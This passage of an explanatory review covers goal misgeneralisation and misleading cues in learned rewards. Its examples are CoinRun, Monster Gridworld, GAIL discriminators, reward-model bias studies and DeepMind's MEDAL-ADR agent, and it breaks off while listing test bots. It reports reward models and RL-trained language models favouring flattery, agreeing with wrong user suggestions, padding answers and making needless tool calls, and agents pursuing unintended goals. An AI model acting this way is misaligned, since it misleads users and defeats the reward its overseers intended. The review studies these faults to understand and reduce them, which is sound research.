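- More comparisons raised success in Feeding from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 60.3% with the full set, but hardly changed it in Itch Scratching. What helped there was an extra input showing whether the robot had just made a proper scratch.
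- Penalising the policy for straying from the kind of behaviour in the training data made performance worse.
- Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own behaviour, over 50 rounds of brief retraining, left performance poor.

The last result is surprising, since a single well-chosen booking would have corrected Alice's assistant. But Tien and colleagues describe it as a preliminary exploration, and longer retraining or better-chosen comparisons might still work. The main results average only three training runs per task, though the gaps in Reacher and Itch Scratching are very large.

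### A classifier as the reward

Adversarial imitation learning, which includes GAIL, learns its reward from demonstrations, without comparisons. A second network, the discriminator, is trained on a mix of steps from the expert's recordings and the learner's runs to output D, the probability that a step came from the expert. The learner's reward rises with D, so RL trains it to take steps that the discriminator rates as likely to be the expert's. The two networks train in turns, with the discriminator retraining as the learner improves.

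The discriminator is trained only to tell two sets of recordings apart, so it can use anything that differs between them. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) compares this to a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. A camera operator rewarded according to that classifier's output may film scenery with no animal in it. In the paper's navigation task, each expert visits an intermediate point on the way to the real target, and the point varies between experts. A discriminator could recognise experts by these detours and so reward the learner for making them.

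Their remedy adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss. It relies on the data coming from several settings, such as different experts, and on a misleading cue being more reliable in some settings than in others. Multiply the discriminator's output (before its conversion to a probability) by a number w, which is fixed at 1. For each setting e, the penalty is

λ × (slope of the loss in setting e as w changes, measured at w = 1)²

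where λ sets the penalty's strength. If the slope isn't zero, the discriminator is too confident or not confident enough for that setting.

Suppose that a detour identifies the expert correctly 90% of the time in one setting and 60% in another, with equal amounts of data from each. Ordinary training on the pooled data settles on 75% confidence, or an output of ln 3 (about 1.10). The slope is then −1.10 × (0.90 − 0.75) = −0.165 in the first setting and +0.165 in the second. These slopes cancel in the pooled loss, so ordinary training leaves the output unchanged, but the penalty squares them before adding, so it remains positive. A feature that is right 75% of the time in both settings has a slope of zero in each and incurs no penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't help against a misleading cue that is equally reliable in every setting, such as snow that appears behind every wolf.

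In the experiments, the penalty usually helped. On a simulated four-legged robot, it raised GAIL's average true reward from 2,163 to 4,291 with one of the two RL algorithms tested, although the spreads were wide (±1,835 and ±1,243). Results in the navigation task were less consistent, and in one configuration GAIL did best without the penalty. Ovinnikov and Buhmann did not measure whether the discriminator had relied on a particular cue before the penalty was added and stopped afterwards. Restraining a discriminator can help training for other reasons, so the higher scores are only weak evidence that the penalty removed misleading cues.

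### Length and flattery in language models

Developers of language models use the Bradley-Terry formula too. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single score. RL then trains another language model to write answers that score highly. Raters may well prefer longer answers because longer answers tend to contain more, so length is an obvious candidate for a misleading cue.

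To separate such cues from quality, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time: extra length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. A second rewrite removed the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten by the model. For each feature, they collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority vote with the scores of four reward models.

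Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. A strong preference for a feature isn't always a mistake. The models scored the list-formatted version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists nearly as much, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs.

The models' training data contain milder versions of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Correct and incorrect feedback are harder to tell apart here than with Alice, because some annotators may have chosen an answer for its jargon, while others may have chosen a better answer that happened to contain it.

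As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general test of reward models. Vagueness and jargon improved most. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They attribute these increases to overcorrection, which is a predictable risk because the feature always appears in the rejected answer in the new pairs, so the model can learn that it is bad rather than irrelevant.

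Something similar may have happened with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model gave the wordy answers higher scores. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, gave wordy answers lower scores and more often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

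Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They kept only questions that a reward model got right, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases.

Their remedy edits the reward model's internal activations without retraining it. They average the activations over wordy answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and treat the result as the direction that represents length. Removing each activation's component along this direction narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers. In the older model, the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same operation failed for agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with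 wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, so a reward model that ignored it would judge answers less accurately.

These tests examine the reward model alone. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how the cues affect language models trained with RL. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a version whose final layer they had edited to depend less on features such as length and flattery. Qwen's average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the ordinary reward model and to 285 with the edited one. Llama's flattery score rose from 0.06 to 0.11 with the ordinary reward model and fell to 0.03 with the edited one. Quality was about the same or slightly better with the edited reward model.

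Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave the flattery and quality scores, and such judges can have the same weaknesses. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three earlier models used as judges chose flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The word counts don't depend on a judge. On a test built from human votes that conflict with an answer's style, the edit raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 32.8% to only 50.8%, which is about chance.

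## How an agent trained on a correct reward picks the wrong cue

An agent can learn a misleading cue even when it copies nobody and its reward is correct in every training episode. The best-known case is CoinRun, the coin game mentioned at the start, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left, and the coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle or monster in between ends the episode, and only the coin earns a reward.

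In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by RL on 100,000 computer-generated levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the monsters and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct. If the agent had got stuck or walked into the first monster, it would have been a capability failure, in which an agent no longer does anything competent.

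Going to the coin and going right earned the same reward on all 100,000 training levels, because the coin was always at the right end. The levels did vary a great deal in their layout and dangers, which is presumably why the agent was so good at getting through them.

### The invisible coin

The score on the moved coins is surprisingly hard to interpret, because an agent that runs to the end of a level bumps into many coins on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That looks like an agent that has half learned to collect coins. But a crude program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got the coin 55.50% of the time. The trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could explain the remaining 3.6 percentage points. (The paper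 promotes a proprietary training method, but this comparison doesn't involve it.)

Shah and colleagues used a better control. They trained agents in 10 runs with different random seeds and evaluated the best version from each run on 1,000 episodes. Then they made the coin invisible, though touching it still earned the reward. An agent that finds the coin by sight should do worse when it can't see it. These agents earned nearly the same reward as before, so they must have been getting their coins by accident.

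Unlike the comparison with the crude program, this control holds the agent's skill at jumping and dodging constant. A large drop in reward would have been harder to interpret, since hiding the coin might simply have confused the agent.

Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than that, so it may have kept a weak tendency to go for coins. The two teams used different networks and RL algorithms, which might explain why their results differ.

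The control shows that the agent wasn't seeking the coin, but not what it was doing instead. In training, the coin always lay next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and each time went through and kept moving right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which still uses CoinRun as its example of goal misgeneralisation, describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, but "moving right" is a more accurate description of this agent's behaviour.

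Their training method also produces a critic, a network output that predicts the remaining reward. The difference between this prediction and the outcome determines which actions training makes more probable. The critic's prediction was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the prediction peaked just before the agent reached the wall, yet the agent kept going. The policy and the critic had learned different cues from the same rewards on the same levels, so a tester can't find out what a policy is pursuing by examining its critic.

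### Putting some coins elsewhere

Langosco and colleagues next trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a fraction of the levels. When that fraction was just 2%, the agents missed far fewer coins in the test, and raising it reduced the misses further.

Shah and colleagues instead trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of each level, and these agents then collected coins placed anywhere in a level. Apparently the training needs enough variation that running to the end sometimes misses the coin, but it doesn't have to include every position the agent will meet later.

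A small amount of variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a cue until it was quite large.

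### Shields after the last monster

Misleading cues can also help the agent get the reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent needs a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half the keys. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which it had already collected.

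There the researchers changed the proportions, but in Monster Gridworld, a game from Shah and colleagues, the agent changes them. The 14 × 14 grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point if a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't outrun them forever. The best policy is to focus on shields while any monsters remain, then on apples.

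Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on those steps does about equally well whether it always prefers shields or prefers them only when there are monsters. In the tests, the agents often destroyed every monster. The agents trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Those trained on 100 steps behaved almost the same as those trained on 200, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random.

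The 25-step agents still ate apples, so the failure was partial. The result is fairly solid by the standards of the field. For each episode length, the researchers trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each.

The test used the same game as training but let it run for longer. The agent's own success produced the distribution shift, because an agent too weak to destroy the monsters would never have reached a grid without them. Competence can therefore take a policy into unfamiliar situations, just as mistakes do in the earlier example of the car that drifts towards the kerb. A test that stops when the training episodes did can miss the fault entirely, so testers should let the agent continue after it has dealt with the problem it was trained on.

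The same paper has a second example, in which the agent learns continuously and the game never resets. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, on a grid that holds up to ten trees. New trees appear with a probability per step of

max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × ln(1 + n) / ln 11)

where n is the number of trees left. This comes to about 0.29 with nine trees standing and 0.09 with one. With none, the next tree takes a million steps on average. While the agent was still bad at chopping, getting better at it always increased its reward. Once it was good at it, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum probability to zero, the trees never came back.

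### Searching the web for the answer to a sum

These games are small, and the researchers designed most of them to produce the fault. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, looked for it in a language model that can search the web and run Python code. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually benefit from Python. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

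They then added a superficial cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. In one run the cue was a made-up web-index label, in another a tag reading "reference", and in a third an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these indicates whether a question requires a search. To test for the cue, they gave the trained model the same maths problems with and without it and calculated

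extra searches = (search rate with the cue) − (search rate without it)

In the table, DeepMath is the source of the maths problems used in training, and GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that the training didn't include.

| Cue in Yang and colleagues | DeepMath, searches with / without cue | GSM8K, searches with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
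| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The largest effect was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index label on GSM8K. Before the RL training, the model almost never searched on maths problems, with or without a cue. When it was trained on the same questions with no cue added, the effect was at most 1.8 points. The model therefore learned the habit because training paired the cue with the task.

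Checking the final answers would not reliably have revealed it. With the web-index label, the model made needless searches on 40% of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label. (The answer-tag instruction did more damage, with accuracy falling from 93.4% to 81.6%.)

### Competence and a matching cue

Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding code-like cues, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to the maths problems. After this training, the model hardly ever ran Python on factual questions that carried such a cue. They suggest that this is because the model hadn't learned the maths task. Over the 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. This explanation makes sense because RL doesn't make a tool call more probable if the call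 doesn't increase the reward, whatever cue is nearby.

Alternatively, the code-like cues may just have been weak. To separate the two explanations, they swapped the cues, putting code-like ones on factual questions and search-like ones on maths. The next table gives the largest increase in needless tool calls for each combination, in percentage points. The first row counts searches and the second counts Python calls.

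| Task that carried the cue in training | Search-like cue | Code-like cue |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (learned) | +39.2 | +3.5 |
| Maths problems (not learned) | +2.2 | +5.2 |

Even the difference of 5.2 is mostly due to something other than training on the cue, because a model trained without the cue showed a difference of 4.1. The effect was large only when a learned task was combined with a matching cue.

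The evidence for the match is stronger than the evidence for competence, because the two results in the first row come from the same task and tool. For competence, the experiment has only one task that the model learned and one that it didn't, and these also differ in subject and tool. Training the model for longer, until it improves at maths, would be a more direct test. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may become more vulnerable to such cues as they become more capable, but one 7-billion-parameter model with one training run per condition isn't enough to establish that.

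The researchers also varied the share of training questions with the cue that were factual, using the answer-tag instruction as the cue. At 100%, the cue added 21.7 points of needless searching on DeepMath. It added 12.1 points at 90% and 11.7 at 80%. At 70% it added nothing, and at 60% and 50% it added 1.4 and 2.1 points, which is about what a model trained without the cue shows. The effect clearly weakens somewhere below 80%, but with only one cue and one run per percentage, the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may be partly due to chance. The researchers leave open whether the threshold holds for other cues or longer training.

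To remove the habit, they changed the reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question. Each unnecessary call lowered the reward by half a point, so a correct answer with one needless search earned 0.5 instead of 1. Needless searching on the maths problems fell to 0.3% or less for all three cues, and accuracy held up. But the published results for this reward cover only maths problems, and an agent that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same figures. The results therefore don't show whether this agent still searched when a factual question required it.

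The original reward scored answers correctly but didn't penalise needless searches. This omission mattered little when the cue appeared only on factual questions, because the model never saw a maths problem with the cue. In the 80% and 90% conditions it did see some, and it could search needlessly on them without penalty. Those conditions partly reflect an incomplete reward, so they are less clear examples than CoinRun of an agent picking the wrong cue despite a correct reward.

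### Rare exceptions and easy cues

In all these cases, the fault faded when cue and goal came apart often enough in training, but "often enough" varied widely. CoinRun needed 2% of levels. In the tool experiment, the habit survived when 20% of the questions with the cue were exceptions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the share needed in three grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. A mouse trained to find cheese that was usually in one corner kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A version of the keys and chests game also needed about 10%. When the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% of levels with the two apart was enough. (The paper's main subject is training methods that seek out these rare levels.)

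Ordinary RL can provably settle on a policy that follows the wrong cue if cue and goal rarely disagree. Suppose the reward for each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of levels in which cue and goal disagree. A policy that follows the cue perfectly may get nothing on those levels, but this lowers its average reward by at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at that policy. With ε = 0.05, for example, training can stop even if the mouse never finds the cheese in 4% of the levels.

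The amount of reward an agent loses on each exception matters, as well as how often exceptions occur. If an agent that ignores the coin misses about two in five randomly placed coins, as in the test by Armstrong and colleagues, then with 2% of such levels it loses only about 0.8% of the available reward (0.02 × 0.41). That was enough to change what the CoinRun agent learned. The language model usually lost no reward for a needless search, which may be why so many more exceptions were needed to change what it learned. The penalty for unnecessary calls increased the reward lost per exception without changing the number of exceptions.

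The tenfold difference probably arises because a corner is easier to learn than a dish. A corner is in the same place in every maze, whereas a dish has to be found, just like the cheese. Lost reward can't be the whole explanation, because a mouse that goes to the wrong place loses the cheese whichever cue it was following. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer cues that are simpler than the intended goal or that appear more often, as keys do compared with opened chests. The search-like labels also fit this explanation if a language model connects a word like "reference" with looking things up more readily than it does a line of Python.

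It is hard to predict which cue an agent will find easy to learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose by colour, taking the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. These agents tended to choose by shape, and crosses attracted them most. Both teams used convolutional networks, the standard type for images.

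An agent's earlier training also affects which cue it picks. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second object didn't have. When the two objects shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents preferred that feature more strongly and learned much less about whatever was new in the second object. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Language models usually go through several stages of training, so a tester who looks for misleading cues only in the last stage may miss some that the model learned earlier.

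## Training an agent to learn from an expert beside it

The DeepMind agent that followed an anti-expert was misled by another agent's behaviour, rather than by part of the scene as in CoinRun and the tool-use experiment. Its designers had trained it to rely on other agents' behaviour because they wanted cultural transmission, in which an agent gains useful behaviour by watching another agent and keeps it after the other has left, all within one episode. They named the agent MEDAL-ADR after the components of its training, several of which came from earlier experiments where agents had also learned to follow an expert without any reward for following.

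### A teacher that knows where the goal is

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Borsa, Munos and colleagues put two agents in a maze with two rooms. The goal was in one of the eight corners, chosen at random for each episode. One agent, the teacher, had the goal's location and went there. The other, the learner, earned a reward for reaching the goal and nothing for staying near the teacher.

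When the learner could see the goal, the teacher made no difference to its final performance or its speed of learning. When it couldn't, it learned to use the teacher's movements and reached the goal in fewer steps than a learner on its own. Theory predicts both results. Adding a teacher to what the learner sees can't lower the best achievable score, because a policy is free to ignore the teacher. It can raise that score only if the teacher's movements carry information that the learner lacks. (This holds for the best possible policy in the training environment. Training may not find that policy, and it may not be the best one if the teacher changes.)

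In a harder version, the learner saw only the area around itself. It learned to find the teacher, get as close as possible and follow it to the goal. It also followed the teacher through a maze of nine rooms, reaching goals it had never seen before. Without the teacher, it went to a goal if one was in sight but otherwise never tried to leave its starting room.

Borsa and colleagues weaned the learner off the teacher by hiding the teacher with a probability that rose in steps from 25% to 100% during training. The learner could then find goals alone, using knowledge stored in its parameters over many episodes. MEDAL-ADR instead had to remember a route it had seen only in the current episode.

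### The cost of exploring alone

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) designed Goal Cycle, a game in which exploring alone tends to lose points. Agents have to visit three identical tiles repeatedly in a hidden order. The first tile and each correct next tile earn a point, and a wrong tile deducts 1.5 points. After the first tile, a guess between the other two is right half the time, so it loses a quarter of a point on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5). Every agent that trained alone ended up visiting one tile and stopping.

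Without the penalty, the same guess would gain half a point on average. Agents that trained on this version found the order by themselves and didn't learn to rely on experts.

With the penalty, a standard RL agent failed even when two experts were on the same grid. Ndousse and colleagues explain why with the formula for the direction in which such a method changes the parameters:

Σₜ Rₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

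Here Rₜ is the reward the learner collects after step t, and ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) is the parameter change that would make its action at that step more probable. If the learner collects no reward after watching an expert, every Rₜ is zero, so the sum is zero and the demonstration doesn't change the parameters.

They therefore added a second objective, predicting the next image from the current one and the learner's own action. When an expert does something new, it causes a prediction error whether or not the learner receives a reward, so the network has to learn how experts move. With this objective, most of the five training runs ended with a higher score than the experts', though some runs with added objectives failed completely.

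Learners could beat the experts because these experts didn't know the order in advance and had to find it by trial and error in each episode. The learners waited while an expert made the mistakes and was penalized for them, then followed it. Learners could also see how well an agent was doing, because agents turned from red towards blue as they collected rewards and lost the blue after a penalty.

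Learners with imperfect experts still outscored agents that had trained alone, but they did less well than learners with near-optimal experts, and only one run in five surpassed the experts it had learned from. In a maze test, learners also coped with two extra agents that moved at random. This shows some ability to ignore useless companions, but random movement looks very different from an expert's, so ignoring it is much easier than ignoring a purposeful agent heading the wrong way.

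Like the learner in the maze, these agents could become dependent on experts. Ndousse and colleagues tracked one agent during training and found that its score kept improving with experts but fell when it was alone, because it had stopped exploring without them. When they switched a copy of the agent to a mix of 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts, it did well in both settings, and it scored higher alone than agents that had only trained alone.

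### Coloured spheres in a hidden order

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* moved this game into a simulated three-dimensional world called GoalCycle3D. The agent must enter coloured spheres in a hidden cyclic order, which it can follow in either direction. To reach the spheres, it walks over bumpy ground, around some obstacles and over others.

Suppose the order is A, B, C, D, E and back to A. The first sphere the agent enters always earns a point. If that is A, entering either B or E next earns another. After B, the agent must go to C. If it enters D instead, it loses a point and the sequence restarts from D, so either C or E is then correct. Re-entering the sphere it has just left earns nothing.

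With n spheres, a random order is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!. This is 1 in 3 for four spheres, 1 in 12 for five and 1 in 60 for six. With five spheres, two of the four remaining spheres are right after the first, then one of three, then one of two, which gives ½ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/12. Guessing also loses points, because a guess at the third of five spheres is right one time in three and so loses a third of a point on average.

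An agent also scores less if it goes round only part of the cycle. In a typical five-sphere game, a scripted bot averaged 23.5 points when it followed the full cycle and 12.6 when it kept to four of the spheres.

The expert, a scripted bot, knew the order from the start, so the agent, unlike the learners in Goal Cycle, had no reason to wait and see whether the bot was right. It also had less evidence of the bot's success. It sensed the world through 14 × 14 simulated laser beams, which returned the type and distance of whatever they hit, and the colour of any sphere. Human players could see each player's score above its head, but the agent couldn't. It received its own reward from the previous step, so it had the information to notice when it had entered a wrong sphere.

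### Measuring cultural transmission

A high score in the bot's company could mean that the agent follows the bot, or that it has learned to solve the game without it. To separate these, the DeepMind team scored each agent in three episodes of the same task: one with the expert present throughout (A_full), one in which the expert disappears halfway (A_half), and one without an expert (A_solo). With E for the expert's own score, the cultural transmission metric is

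CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

The table works it out for five agents with invented scores, where the expert scores 20.

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows less well, remembers most of it | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Solves the game without the expert | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
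| Achieves nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team acknowledges that a value of 0.75 can come from an agent that only follows the expert or from one that both follows and remembers, but does both imperfectly. The best and worst agents can both get 0, so the metric is meaningful only alongside the score. Because the expert is always right when it is present, an agent can reach 1 without being able to tell a good demonstrator from a bad one.

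### The ingredients of MEDAL-ADR

The first five letters of the name stand for memory, expert, dropout and attention loss, and ADR stands for automatic domain randomisation. To find out what each ingredient contributes, the team ran ablations, training the agent again with one ingredient missing. They trained each version ten times.

- The memory is a recurrent network (an LSTM) with 512 units, which carries information from one step to the next. Without it, the agent's average score stayed around zero.
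- The expert is the bot. Agents that trained without it also scored about zero. They learned to avoid the spheres altogether, even though the first one always earns a point.
- Expert dropout hides the bot for part of an episode, so that the agent has to remember what it saw. At each step, the bot switches between visible and hidden with a small probability. At the initial setting of 20/1,800, this happens about 20 times in an episode of 1,800 steps. Without dropout, the agent scored more points early in training but came to depend on the bot's presence.
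- The attention loss is the extra objective of predicting where the bot is. Without it, the agent treated the bot as background noise and again scored about zero.
- Automatic domain randomisation varies the tasks and widens the variation as the agent improves. When the team used the full range of tasks from the start, the metric was only half as high in the hardest tests. When they used only the most difficult settings, the agent hardly learned at all.

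Removing the expert also removes dropout and the attention loss, since both need an expert. The other results are easier to interpret, but they don't show that every agent of this kind needs every component. The learner in Borsa and colleagues' maze had no attention loss and still learned to follow. It lost only time when it visited a wrong corner, so it could keep exploring until it found that rewards tended to come near the teacher.

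A separate test confirms the benefit of dropout. The bot demonstrated the route for 900 steps and then disappeared for good. MEDAL-ADR kept scoring well for several more 900-step periods, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. An agent trained without dropout, much like those of Ndousse and colleagues, failed as soon as the bot disappeared.

It is less clear whether MEDAL-ADR stores the order of the spheres or just the path along the ground. The team suggests testing this by moving the spheres at the moment the expert disappears while keeping their order the same.

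### The phase that the final agent never reached

An agent trained without domain randomisation, on four spheres in a small flat world, went through four phases.

| Phase | Behaviour | CT metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learns to move and explores, with little gain in score | Low |
| 2 | Follows the bot | Rises to 0.75 |
| 3 | Remembers the order when the bot is hidden | Approaches 1 |
| 4 | Finds the order without the bot | Falls back towards 0 |

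In the fourth phase, the agent tried spheres, worked out the order from the results, and went round the cycle more efficiently than the bot. Its score kept rising while the metric fell. The team didn't see this skill develop in agents that hadn't first learned to follow, presumably because an agent without an expert gives up on the spheres before it can learn to experiment.

With four spheres, a careful agent can find the right order by experimenting and make at most one mistake. There are only three possible cycles, which differ in the sphere that lies opposite A. If the agent goes from A to B and loses a point, B must be opposite A, which settles the order. If B is right, the sphere opposite A comes next, and it is either C or D. The agent tries one and learns the order whether or not the choice is right. One lost point matters little in an episode that can bring in 20 or so.

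The final agent didn't reach this phase, and the team had designed the training to prevent it. They wanted to study cultural transmission, so they needed tasks in which learning from the bot always brought more reward than working alone. MEDAL-ADR trained on five spheres, which allow twelve cycles instead of three. Domain randomisation then made the worlds larger, bumpier and more cluttered as the agent improved, so each wrong guess presumably wasted more time.

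The training system adjusted the difficulty based on the metric rather than the score. At regular intervals, it ran the three test episodes with one setting at the edge of its current range, such as the largest world so far. It widened the range if the average metric was above 0.85 and narrowed it if the average was below 0.75. In a simpler experiment that varied only the size of the world, the metric rose to nearly 1 and then stayed above 0.7 instead of collapsing. These curves come from single representative runs, but the difference from the run without domain randomisation is large.

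The method depends on making the tasks harder before the agent becomes independent of the bot. Once the agent no longer needed the bot, the metric would drop, and the system would make the tasks easier, as if the agent were struggling. Easier tasks would probably make the agent even less dependent on the bot.

The system varied seven settings for MEDAL-ADR: the size of the world, the density of two kinds of obstacle, the height and spacing of the bumps, the bot's speed, and how often the bot appeared and disappeared. Whenever the bot was visible, it followed a correct order. The paper describes the changes to the bot as reducing the expert's reliability, but they did so only in the sense that a slow or absent bot gives less help. Over more than 300 hours of training, at about 4 million steps an hour, following the bot and going to the right sphere were almost the same thing. The bot's path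 was therefore a misleading cue, and the measures that prevented the agent from becoming independent also kept that cue useful.

### Matching the expert's direction

An agent might behave differently when a bot is nearby without learning anything from what the bot does. To rule this out, the team borrowed a two-option test that Dawson and Foss introduced in a 1965 study of budgerigars. In this test, some animals watch a demonstrator solve a task one way, others watch it solved another way, and the experimenter checks whether each animal uses the method it saw.

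In every GoalCycle3D task, both directions around the cycle earn the same reward. The team ran pairs of episodes in which the bot went one way and then the other. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle that the agent, MEDAL-ADR, completed went in the bot's direction. If the agent had chosen independently, it would have matched the bot about half the time, so it must have learned the direction from the bot. But because both directions are right, this test can't show whether the agent would stop copying a bot that was wrong. In later tests, it kept copying a wrong bot.

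The agent could also learn from a person. For tests during training, the team replayed one member's recorded movements in larger worlds than the agent had trained in. The final metric was 0.85 on flat ground with four spheres, and lower with five. This is good evidence that the agent can follow something other than the bot, but the tests used only one human player, so they are weak evidence about people in general.

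### Neurons that respond to the expert

The team also looked for signs of the expert in the agent's memory. They ran a trained agent for 200 episodes, recorded the activity of all 512 memory units at each step, and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity whether the expert was present. The classifier put over 90% of its weight on a few units, which the paper calls "social neurons". Their activity changed sharply when the expert disappeared. The classifier could still detect the expert from these units when all the others were set to random values. In an agent trained without the attention loss, the classifier did poorly and no units stood out.

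The attention loss therefore seems to have taught the agent to represent whether an expert is present. But the researchers randomised the units only in the classifier's input, not in the agent while it was playing, so the experiment doesn't show how much the agent's actions depend on them. The experiment also tested only for the expert's presence, not whether the expert was right.

Another unit became active whenever the agent entered a sphere, whether or not it earned a point. The response was weaker for wrong spheres when the agent was alone, but not when an expert was present. This observation comes from plots of a few episodes, but it suggests that the expert's presence may change how the agent processes its own mistakes.

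### The version in Nature Communications

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) is a journal article that presents the 2022 work under a new title, and its abstract now describes the agent's skill as "few-shot imitation". The changes are mainly in presentation. Its supplement keeps the reward rule, network settings and task ranges from 2022, and now contains the detailed results on domain randomisation.

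The paper's glossary defines imitation as copying the important features of a demonstrator's behaviour, and cultural transmission as the extent to which the agent's score improves during and after the expert's presence. It classes imitation as a kind of cultural transmission, but an agent that perfectly copies a wrong order from the demonstrator meets the definition of imitation and not that of cultural transmission, because its score gets worse.

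## Replacing the expert with an anti-expert

Throughout MEDAL-ADR's training, following the expert bot earned the same points as going to the right spheres. Testing which of the two the agent learned requires a bot that walks to the wrong spheres as purposefully as the expert walks to the right ones. When Shah and colleagues paired the agent with such a bot, the agent kept following it and incurred repeated penalties.

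### How to run the test

The researchers kept the finished agent's parameters fixed. Each test episode used a square world, 32 metres on a side, with five spheres and computer-generated obstacles. As in training, the right order varied between episodes and the agent couldn't see it. The bot had come and gone at random in training, but they switched this dropout off for the test, so the agent always had a bot to follow.

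They used three kinds of bot:

- The expert goes to the right next sphere.
- The anti-expert always goes to a wrong next sphere.
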